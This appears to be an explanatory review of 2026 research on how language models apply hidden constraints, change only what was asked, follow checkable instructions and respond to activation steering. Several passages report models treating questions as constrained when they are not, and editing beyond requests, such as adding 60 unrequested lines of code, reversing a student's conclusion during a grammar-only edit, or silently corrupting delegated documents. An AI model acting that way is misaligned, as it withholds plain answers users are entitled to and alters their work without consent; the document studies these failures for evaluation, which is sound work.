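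Presence was again the hardest kind of constraint. Across the ten models, p_A was 73% on presence questions and at least 92% on every other kind. GPT-5.4 chose the right action in only 47% of presence cases. Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem. That is true of the group as a whole, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96%. There are only 16 presence pairs, and choosing between two options is easier than giving open-ended advice. On this evidence, though, the best models of mid-2026 rarely missed a constraint, and most of their errors came from applying one that wasn't there.

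### Tasks full of irrelevant numbers

Models do much worse when a question gives them a lot to calculate. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "salience bias" for the tendency to be swayed by prominent but irrelevant details, especially numbers. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 tasks that can't be done. In one, a user has to move 300 kilograms of fine sand by hand in an open funnel, which the sand would run straight out of. The user gives the distance, the walking speed, the load per trip and the price per trip, then asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost.

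Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models but avoided the trap in only 54.8% of tasks. GPT-5.5 managed 45.5%, and eight models were below 30%. Success fell as the number of irrelevant figures rose. To succeed, a model had to identify the problem and decline to do the calculation. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did so in 27% of tasks. In another 44%, it recognised the problem early but did the calculation anyway.

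Like Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues consists of questions selected because strong models had failed them, so these scores are weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary use. The four models used for the selection included the two that scored best, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and this lowered their scores.

Wu and colleagues also argue that models fail because the task suppresses knowledge they already have. They took the cases in which four models had recognised the problem but carried on, and asked about the fact without the task, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. Every model answered at least 90% of these questions correctly. This is good evidence that the models knew the fact in those cases, but they had already shown that they knew it when they recognised the problem. The experiment left out the cases in which a model never mentioned the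 problem, where ignorance would be a more plausible explanation.

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in any of these studies, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April 2026. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 score about as well as people on SimpleBench's trick questions, so they may do better on these studies' questions too. But SimpleBench has no Removed versions, so it can't show whether the later models are better at telling which questions have a catch or just treat more questions as if they had one.

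### Prompts that remind the model

If a model has the relevant fact and doesn't use it, a reminder might be enough. Jo tested this on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recommended walking on all 20 tries without extra instructions. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result before giving a recommendation, it got 17 of 20 right. In all 17, it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, but in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person. Telling the model where the car was parked helped much less; it got six of 20 right.

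The benefit disappeared in a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered the question correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo put the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of a product that coaches people for job interviews, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user's profile and in six of 20 with another's.

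Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its answer before its reasoning. In one manual test, it opened by recommending walking, then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But the order can't be the whole explanation, because with the profile that produced no correct answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt seems to have prevented that reasoning as well as delaying it. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the instructions, so nobody can tell how many of the 100 correct answers were due to them.

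A reminder can also make a model cautious about everything, and a test that uses only Active questions would count that as an improvement. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 with three prompts, which told models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Testing each prompt on four models gave 12 comparisons. Only one gain in selectivity held up after correction for the number of comparisons, a 0.04 rise in S for DeepSeek R1 when it was told to break the goal into steps.

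A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action when it was unnecessary 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on Active questions barely changed, so a test without the Removed versions would not have revealed the problem.

On the 500-prompt test, telling Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions made it less reliable on questions with a constraint, which the instruction was supposed to help with. The share of these questions it answered correctly on all ten tries fell from 67% to 57%. The share across all questions still rose from 51% to 58%, because the model improved on questions without a constraint.

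The CORE-100 result may understate what prompts can do. Models had to put their answer on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason privately beforehand would have had to choose before it listed any conditions. Jo blames that order for the failures in the longer prompt. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, showed the only clear gain. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and none of the prompts clearly helped it. GPT-5.4 had plenty of room to improve on presence questions, yet none of the prompts raised its overall accuracy on Active questions by more than half a percentage point.

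Wu and colleagues report much larger gains on SaliTrap. When they told models to check first whether the task was physically possible, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%. However, every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that called everything impossible would score 100%. The researchers would need to add similar tasks that are possible, such as moving the sand in a bucket, to find out how much of the gain comes from better judgement.

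### When the grader enforces the constraint

Paired tests can also go wrong if another language model marks the answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose correct marks they already knew. When its instructions included only the question, the correct answer and the response, it marked all 480 correctly. When they also gave it the Active version's description of the constraint for both versions, it still marked every Active answer correctly but rejected 95 of the 96 correct answers to Removed questions. A grader with those instructions would make almost any model look over-cautious.

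This may explain a conflict with an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried similar prompts on ten models, used a language model to grade the answers, and found that over-activation rose by more than 40 percentage points on average. In CORE-100, where a simple program read the chosen option, most prompts changed over-activation by only a few points.

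### What answers can reveal about reasoning

High selectivity shows that a model's answer depends on the constraint, but not how. A model might work out that a couch is too heavy to carry, or it might have seen many sentences in which people move couches by van and lamps by hand. Either would give the right answer to both versions. Li and colleagues therefore limit their claims to behaviour. When they describe a model as right for the wrong reason, they mean only that it answered the Active version correctly and the Removed version incorrectly. A model's written explanation doesn't settle how it reached its answer either. Sonar, for example, used the same argument to support both walking and driving.

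Li, Krishnan and Padman also examined the internal numerical states of two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those states whether the model had just read an Active or a Removed question. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88% for GPT-OSS. The strength of its signal correlated only weakly with the model's preference between the two answers (0.13 and 0.22). The researchers conclude that the models encode the constraint but make little use of it.

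The probe's success is weaker evidence of knowledge than it sounds. The researchers built their question pairs from the 500-prompt test, where the two versions usually differ in length and wording as well as in the constraint, so the probe could have learned to detect some of those other differences. Even if it did detect the constraint, that would show only that the information was present, not that the model could use it.

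Their second experiment tested directly whether the models use the fact. The researchers gave each model a version of the question that stated the constraint, copied the model's internal state at one layer, and inserted that state while the model was processing the ordinary Active question. In Qwen3-14B, this raised the log-probability advantage of the correct answer from 1.4 to 7.8. Doing the same on Removed questions lowered that advantage by only 0.8, so the change didn't simply make the model more cautious. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect on either type of question, though the researchers changed only one layer, and changing several might have worked. So far, the claim that a model has the fact but fails to apply it has direct causal support in one of the two models they examined.

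## Measuring whether a model changes only what was asked

A program can mark the response to a question with a hidden constraint because the question has a right answer. A request to change something is harder to mark. If a user wants a slightly more formal email to a landlord, a test that checks only for formality would pass a version that reads like a solicitor's letter, even if it was also longer, harder to read and missing the user's line about the garden.

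Pass-or-fail scores miss the same problem in code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gave models a short Python function with a mistake in one line. Correcting that line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks on the input that no test required. Its version also passed, so it gets the same pass-or-fail score as the one-line fix, even though a colleague would have to review 60 new lines.

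### Treating a request as a point

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, measure how far a rewritten text misses the request. They score texts on several properties, each from 0 to 1, and treat the scores as coordinates. The source text is one point, the request is another, and the model's output is a third. Steering error is the straight-line distance from the output to the request:

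E = √Σᵢ (zᵢ* − ẑᵢ)²

Here zᵢ* is the requested value of property i and ẑᵢ is its value in the output. An error of zero means the user got exactly what they asked for.

Two outputs can have the same error for different reasons, so the researchers split it into two parts. Steering miscalibration is changing the requested property by too much or too little (it has nothing to do with confidence calibration). Side effects are changes in other directions, which the paper calls orthogonality. The formulas are equivalent to

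M = |r − a| / r

S = b / m

M is miscalibration and S is the side-effect score. The distance from the source to the request is r, and the distance from the source to the output is m. The model's change has two parts: a, in the requested direction, and b, at right angles to it.

Suppose the email scores 0.4 for formality and 0.4 for reading difficulty, written (0.4, 0.4). The user wants a formality of 0.7 and the same difficulty, so the request is (0.7, 0.4). The model's version scores (0.6, 0.6). It misses the request by 0.1 on formality and 0.2 on difficulty, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.22. Formality rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so the shortfall is a third. The text moved √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, in total. The 0.2 change in difficulty was at right angles to the request, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

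The table compares this output with three others for the same request:

| Output | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6): a bit too informal, harder to read | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| (0.9, 0.4): far too formal | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.6): right formality, harder to read | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 |
| (0.4, 0.4): unchanged | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |

The far-too-formal email and the email with the right formality are equally far from the request, but only the second has a side effect. An unchanged email gets a perfect side-effect score (S), so S means little without M.

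The two parts combine as E² = (rM)² + (mS)². Since m is the amount the model changed, a model that starts making larger changes can have a lower S and still end up just as far from the request.

### The rewriting experiment

Chang and colleagues measured four properties with fixed formulas, so that errors would come from the model being tested and not from another model's judgement:

- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the length of sentences and words.
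- Formality compares the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections.
- Vocabulary diversity depends on how long a text goes on before its words start to repeat.
- Length is the number of words.

The researchers took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes, and created 32 requests for each, giving 2,048 tasks. Each request called for changes of between 0.1 and 0.7 in three of the four properties and no change in the fourth. A program put the requests into words, adding "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The prompt also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward.

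The models came from OpenAI's GPT series (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1) and its small reasoning models, Meta's Llama 3 series, Qwen3, and versions of DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing property values at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. A program that returns every text unchanged is a more informative baseline. Under the study's rules for generating requests, its error would be roughly 0.65, so these two models removed only about a third of the distance between the source and the request.

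Larger models were better at changing texts by the requested amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly decreased. The lowest median side-effect score on a single attempt was 0.718, for Llama 3.3 70B, so a typical output moved about as far at right angles to the requested direction as along it. A change in a random direction would typically score about 0.9.

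### What else the scores pick up

The 0.718 figure overstates side effects in the everyday sense of unrequested changes. Suppose a user wants the email to be both more formal and harder to read, a request of (0.7, 0.7), and the model returns (0.7, 0.4). It has made one requested change, skipped the other and altered nothing else. Its side-effect score is still 0.71 because the change it made was at an angle to the one requested. Each request in the experiment changed three properties, so some of the measured side effects must have come from models making the requested changes unevenly. This is a steering failure, but a user would call the result incomplete.

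Vague wording may account for some of the miscalibration. The researchers sorted requested and actual changes into the same bands, so a model asked to change a text "slightly" could land anywhere in that band without penalty. But the bands don't always match ordinary usage. The scale for length runs from 78 to 1,509 words, so "longer" on its own meant adding between about 290 and 720 words. Few people who ask for a longer version of a 150-word email want more than 430 words.

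The formulas are also crude. The one for reading difficulty is

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

In one example, a model made a celebrity news story more informal by adding filler such as "totally" and "like". This lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6, although most readers wouldn't find the filler nearly three school years harder to read. When Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare source texts with their rewrites, its judgments matched the scoring formulas 84% of the time on length, 73% on difficulty and formality, and 67% on vocabulary diversity. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. A model that small is a weak judge, so the formulas may be more accurate than these percentages imply.

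The experiment deliberately gives unusual requests as much weight as common ones. People often want a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. Results barely changed when the researchers stopped spreading the source texts evenly over the range of scores, but the requests were random combinations in both versions. The median error therefore doesn't estimate how often a model disappoints ordinary users.

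### Properties that move together

Some results show side effects more directly. When requests to Llama 3.3 70B mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, texts that became harder to read also tended to become more formal. The model's median error was lower when the user wanted both properties to rise or both to fall (0.404) than when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions (0.535). The GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models had the same problem.

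This is probably because difficulty and formality occur together in ordinary text. Contracts and academic papers are formal and hard to read, while messages between friends are neither. A model trained on such text has seen few examples of hard but informal writing. The formulas don't require this link, since they measure difficulty by the length of words and sentences and formality by parts of speech.

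A smaller analysis by Chang and colleagues complicates this explanation, suggesting that the model itself creates some of the entanglement. They removed the changes they could predict from the source text and the request from Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites. In the remaining changes, many of the links between properties ran in the opposite direction to those in the source texts. Their interpretation is plausible, but they had chosen the source texts for variety, so those texts are a poor guide to the links in the model's training data.

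### Rewording, resampling and retraining

The researchers tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B. The easiest was to reword the prompt, for instance to have the model plan its edits or to suggest specific ones, such as using fewer contractions. Adding suggestions and dropping the instruction not to change anything else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed high under every prompt. That instruction reduced side effects slightly, but it also made the model change too little of what the user wanted changed.

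Choosing the best of several attempts worked better. With four attempts per request, the small Llama model's median error fell to 0.404, lower than any model achieved on a single attempt. The model could therefore write suitable versions but seldom did so on the first attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts, up to 128, lowered the error by at most 0.031. Picking the best attempt also requires a numerical target and a program that scores the text, which someone asking for a slightly more formal email doesn't have.

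The third remedy was reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for outputs closer to the request. To keep the problem simple, the researchers used only reading difficulty and formality, and asked for a change in one of them. The table gives average scores, which are not comparable with the medians for four properties:

| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
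| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training, one attempt | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training cut the error by more than half, and one attempt by the trained model beat the best of 128 by the untrained model. Nearly all of the gain came from better calibration. The paper's text reports that side effects fell to 0.121, but that figure is for the best of 128 attempts, and the trained model's side effects score was slightly worse than before training. That comparison understates how well the trained model did, because the untrained model returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which produces no side effects, and the trained model never did. When the researchers rewarded only the absence of side effects, side effects fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than leaving every text unchanged.

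Chang and colleagues also report that training made the model control the two properties more independently. Before training, the average side-effect score was 0.114 higher for requests that moved the properties in opposite directions than for requests that moved them together. After training, the gap was 0.005. But the gap shrank mostly because the score on requests that moved the properties together worsened, from 0.216 to 0.322. The score on opposite requests improved only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

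One of their examples is more encouraging, because it shows that formality and reading difficulty can be separated, at least by a trained model. The request was to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read. The untrained model replaced short words with long ones and kept the long sentences, which made the post much harder to read. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5, so the post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

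### Newer models and other kinds of editing

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies test newer models for the same failure, but they use different measures, so their scores can't directly extend the earlier results.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories and tracked 13 features of style. When the prompt asked for an improved version with the same meaning, all three models shifted all 13 features in the same direction. On average, contractions fell by 31% and commas rose by 67%, while a measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. Someone who asks for an improvement may well want more varied vocabulary, so these changes are not necessarily side effects.

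Asking the models to preserve the author's voice is a fairer test. With this prompt, the average shift fell from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations, a reduction of about a third, but vocabulary diversity still rose by 35%. GPT-5.4 and Claude overcorrected on contractions, using slightly more than the authors had. The average shift was 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.97 for Gemini.

Models can make large changes even when asked for minimal edits. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. When told to make only necessary corrections, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed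 the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

Some edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The expert feedback often called for substantive changes, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only grammar and may explain some of the rewriting. But the shifts in emotional language were even larger when the researchers left out the feedback. All three models are small and cheap, so stronger ones may make fewer such changes.

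Side effects also occur when a user asks for a style in a single word. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, told eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to use one of thirteen styles, such as friendly, expert or polite. Another model then compared each reply with a neutral one of about the same length. If a style had no effect on some other quality, the styled replies should have won half of the comparisons on that quality. In 59% of the pairings of a style with another quality, they won at most 40% or at least 60%.

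Many of those shifts are expected, since an expert reply ought to seem more professional. A shift is more of a problem when it weakens another quality the user might also want. In everyday conversation, friendly replies by Google's Gemma 4 31B beat neutral ones on professionalism only 16% of the time. A forced choice shows how often a reply is less professional but not by how much, so the difference in each reply could be slight. Asking for a friendly but professional reply raised the figure to 61%. Across all the models, prompts of this kind restored an average of 28.5 points of the affected quality but lowered the requested one by 13.5 points. Further training and activation steering, which alters a model's internal states as it runs, lowered the requested quality by more.

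Code allows a more exact measurement, because a researcher can take a working program and break it. Zhu and colleagues put one or two small mistakes into each of 400 Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. They scored each successful repair by its excess:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the broken code, G is the known small repair and M is the model's version. The function d counts the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, and divides by the length of the longer version. The excess averaged 0.195, or about a fifth of the code. Some large edits are reasonable alternatives, but when the researchers checked 100 repairs with a high excess, about 82% of those they could classify contained unnecessary changes.

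Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131, leaving two-thirds of it in place, and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. This partly contradicts Chang and colleagues, who found prompts ineffective against side effects. However, the tasks differ. A programmer who wants a bug fixed wants nearly everything else to stay the same, whereas the rewriting experiment asked for three substantial changes at once. Its default prompt also already banned other changes.

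Models that were good at repairs did not always make small ones. GPT-5.5, on its high reasoning setting, fixed 82% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which also had a high success rate. In one family of coding models, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Reasoning for longer helped some models but not others.

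Training a model to keep its edits small had a clearer effect. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only correct repairs, its excess editing on unfamiliar kinds of mistake was 0.189. When they also rewarded small edits, the excess was 0.050, and the model repaired slightly more functions. Its score on a separate coding test did not fall. This fits Epoch AI's contingent explanation, in which each ability takes separate work.

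Small unrequested changes matter more when a model edits the same document many times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a test of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from programming to music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models did worse. At a steady rate, that would be about 1.4% per interaction. But the errors were sparse and severe, so someone who checked only a few edits could easily miss them.

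## Steering by instructions, further training and internal activations

Most people who want a model to behave differently can only write instructions. Anyone who has a copy of the model's parameters can also train it further, or alter its internal numerical states while it runs (activation steering). To get a slightly more formal email, someone could ask for one, use a version of the model trained to write formally, or turn up a setting that pushes the model's internal states towards formality. These methods differ in how precisely they produce the intended change and in how much else they change.

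### Instructions that a program can check

Formality is hard to grade, so researchers often test instruction following with requirements that a few lines of code can check. The best-known test, IFEval, dates from 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including word counts and compulsory keywords, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). Papers that use it, such as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), often report both the share of requirements met and the share of prompts in which every requirement is met. If a model gets two prompts with three requirements each and misses one requirement, it meets 83% of the requirements but completes only 50% of the prompts.

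IFEval soon became too easy. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%. The paper introduces a harder test, IFBench, to see whether models can follow requirements they have not been trained on. It has 300 prompts and 58 new types of requirement, such as writing two statements for every question, or putting every third word in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did better. These models are now old, so their scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

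Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning that they had learned its 25 requirements and not the general skill. The gap in scores doesn't prove this, because the researchers deliberately made the new requirements challenging. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they trained a small model on IFEval's types of requirement but with different numbers, for instance sentence limits between 20 and 40 when the test's limits were between 1 and 20. That model consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. A model that had fully learned what "at most N sentences" means should have done equally well with any N.

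### Many requirements at once

Small failure rates add up over many requirements, just as they do over an agent's many steps. If a model meets each of ten requirements 97% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all ten about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). An editor who gave the model ten such style rules would therefore find at least one broken rule in about a quarter of its drafts. If the failures are not independent, the share of drafts that follow all ten rules could be anywhere from 70%, if no two rules ever fail in the same draft, to 97%, if they always fail together.

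Pyatkin and colleagues gave five older open models prompts with up to five requirements each. The models met every requirement in only 6% to 26% of their answers. Of the fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one requirement and 2% to prompts with five. If there were equally many prompts with each number of requirements, models that met each requirement 44% of the time, independently of the others, would produce roughly this pattern.

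Users also add requirements as a conversation goes on. To imitate this, Pyatkin and colleagues had a model answer a request first, and then asked it to rewrite the answer to meet a requirement. One 7-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on single-message prompts, met IFBench requirements 72% of the time when they came later and 46% of the time when they came with the original task, possibly because it then had a finished answer to edit. A second model, trained in the same way but from an earlier starting point, did slightly worse on the rewrites (50% against 56%). The test did not require either model to keep following an earlier requirement while meeting a new one.

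*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that left out a necessary detail or needed a tool the agent did not yet have. The agent had to ask for the detail or explain that it could not proceed, then use the right tool once the user supplied what was missing. With written instructions on how to decide, three models made the right first decision in 41% to 66% of cases. Where the task needed a second step, they got both steps right in only 21% to 45%. In longer conversations, where later actions depended on earlier ones, they succeeded 1% to 9.5% of the time. These models have only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and leading models would probably do much better, but the drop from one step to two is large even for models of this size.

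### Training a model to comply

Further training changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour persists without a reminder in every prompt. The experiments on text rewriting and code repair showed that reinforcement learning can improve control over whatever the developer rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3, rewarding the model for each checkable requirement it met. Its score rose from 81% to 92% on IFEval and from 26% to 45% on IFBench.

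The model's answers got worse in other respects. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the general quality of answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its arithmetic and MMLU scores fell by only one or two points, so it had mostly kept its knowledge, but it had learned to put the requirements ahead of the task. One prompt asked which price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required an answer of at least 972 words that included "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". An overtrained model repeated the required words in bold, over and over.

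When the researchers added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped back to 30%, leaving about a quarter of the original gain. They suggest looking for better combinations of rewards.

### How instruction tuning can narrow a model's range

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, can also make some kinds of steering harder. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied what they call in-context steerability, the ability to use information in the prompt to override the model's usual answers. For example, a model might see how one person answered several survey questions and have to predict that person's next answer, which may differ from the typical one.

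They collected more than 90 tasks of this kind from over 40 sources. For each of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, they compared the base model, which had learned only to predict text, with the developer's instruction-tuned version. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train models on. On ordinary tests of ability, by contrast, the tuned version was better in eight of 24 comparisons and worse in two.

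Many of the losses in accuracy were small, but the tuned models put far too much probability on their chosen answers. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from 22% to under 2%. An agent that is almost certain of the wrong preference has little reason to ask users what they prefer.

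Sorensen and colleagues also gave the models 22 tasks with many right answers and asked for 100 answers to each. The table shows how many different valid answers they got, averaged over the three model families. It includes Spectrum Tuning, the researchers' alternative to ordinary instruction tuning:

| | Description of the task only | Description and three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8 | 44.2 |
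| Ordinary instruction tuning | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Without examples, the base models mostly failed to give valid answers. The instruction-tuned models nearly always gave valid answers but repeated the same few. Instruction tuning therefore made the models easier to direct with a plain request, but it cut the variety of their answers by more than half when the prompt also included examples.

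Spectrum Tuning trains the base model on sequences that each contain a task description followed by several outputs in random order. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. It sees only the description before predicting the first output, so it does best by spreading its probability over every output that fits. As it sees more examples, it has to shift towards what the particular person or source tends to produce. On multiple-choice tasks not used in training, the resulting models were about as accurate as the base models in 10 of 15 comparisons and more accurate in three.

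With this method, the models regained one kind of steerability but lost some of another, often ignoring requirements such as answering in five words. They also did worse on general tests than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The study can't show which part of the developers' post-training caused the narrowing, but Sorensen and colleagues suspect that too much training on tasks with a single right answer partly caused it.

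### Computing and adding a direction

As a model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. The simplest method starts with two sets of examples, such as formal and informal text, and records the activations for both at one layer. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

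v = average(h for formal text) − average(h for informal text)

While the model is writing, a program adds this direction to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, h′ is the altered list, and α is the strength setting. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the formal average is (3, 1) and the informal average is (1, 2), the direction is (2, −1). With a strength of 0.5, activations of (2, 2) become (3, 1.5). A larger α pushes the activations further towards formality, an α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α pushes them towards informality.

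The strength of activation steering can be set to any value, whereas instructions rely on vague words such as "slightly". Its effect also seems to change fairly smoothly with strength. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried five strengths for each behaviour, all within a range that left the text readable. Another model's ratings of the behaviour changed in nearly a straight line as the strength increased. Beyond that range, the text breaks down.

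*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that moderate steering strength usually works best. Raising the strength makes the target behaviour more obvious, but after a point the model stops answering the question properly and writes less fluently. The effect was clearest for broad targets, while changing the strength helped less with narrow ones and had less predictable results.

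### Control weakens as the target becomes more specific

Xu and colleagues built the SteerEval benchmark to compare broad and narrow targets. Each target has three levels. For example, the model should sound enthusiastic at the first level, show this through celebratory emphasis at the second, and use the word "hooray" at the third. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets involving sentiment, personality and language features.

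GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the target, how well it followed the user's request and how fluent it was. The researchers combined the ratings in a way that gives a low score if any of the three is low. The table has the results for sentiment with Gemma 2 9B:

| | Enthusiastic tone | A way of showing it | An exact word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
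| Written instruction | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Difference of averages | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Direction learned by training (RePS) | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

Activation steering set a general tone about as well as a written instruction did. When the goal was an exact word, the difference of averages hardly worked, and even the trained direction scored little more than half as high as the instruction. The comparison somewhat favours instructions, because an instruction can name the word while the other methods have to learn it from examples. But a user who wants a particular word would also name it, so instructions have this advantage in practice too.

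Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in newer tests. For each of five requirements, such as answering in lowercase, they computed directions in the model's activations from questions with and without the instruction. They then added the direction while the model answered a question that didn't mention the requirement. The best of these methods met the requirements 28% to 39% of the time, depending on the model, while written instructions succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. When the requirement was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every internal method failed every time on all three models. Adding the same direction throughout an answer can make a kind of wording more likely, but it is a poor way to get a specific sentence in a specific place.

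RealControlBench also covers decisions about using tools, mathematical accuracy, the length of the model's reasoning, and judging whether an agent's next command is safe. No method was best throughout. On the safety judgements, one internal method got 48% right with Qwen3-8B, compared with 47% for written instructions and 37% with no steering. It also beat instructions with Gemma 2 9B, but not with Llama 3.1 8B. On mathematics, the best internal method raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 84%, while written instructions lowered it to 79%. With 280 problems, differences this small could be due to chance.

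The tests of reasoning length show why it matters to measure other effects as well as the target. With Llama 3.1 8B, written instructions shortened the reasoning by 30%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Of the methods that steered internal activations, the most effective shortened the reasoning by 23%, but accuracy fell to 34%.

Steering can also depend on the exact prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed one steering strength for each method, as a company would have to in practice. On a hallucination test with Llama 2 7B, an old model, one method raised accuracy from 58% to 84% and another lowered it to 28%. The better method lost some of its effect when the researchers added a role-play introduction to the prompt.

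### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Chang and colleagues measured side effects on four properties of a text in their rewriting experiment. Ong and colleagues measured side effects on 67 behaviours, including being concise, showing initiative and refusing harmful requests. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time and generated about 128,000 responses per model. Another model then rated every response from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours.

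Steering one behaviour significantly changed the ratings of 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, which most readers might not notice in a single response, but the largest exceeded a full point. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the specific directions used for each behaviour and not just from disturbing the model.

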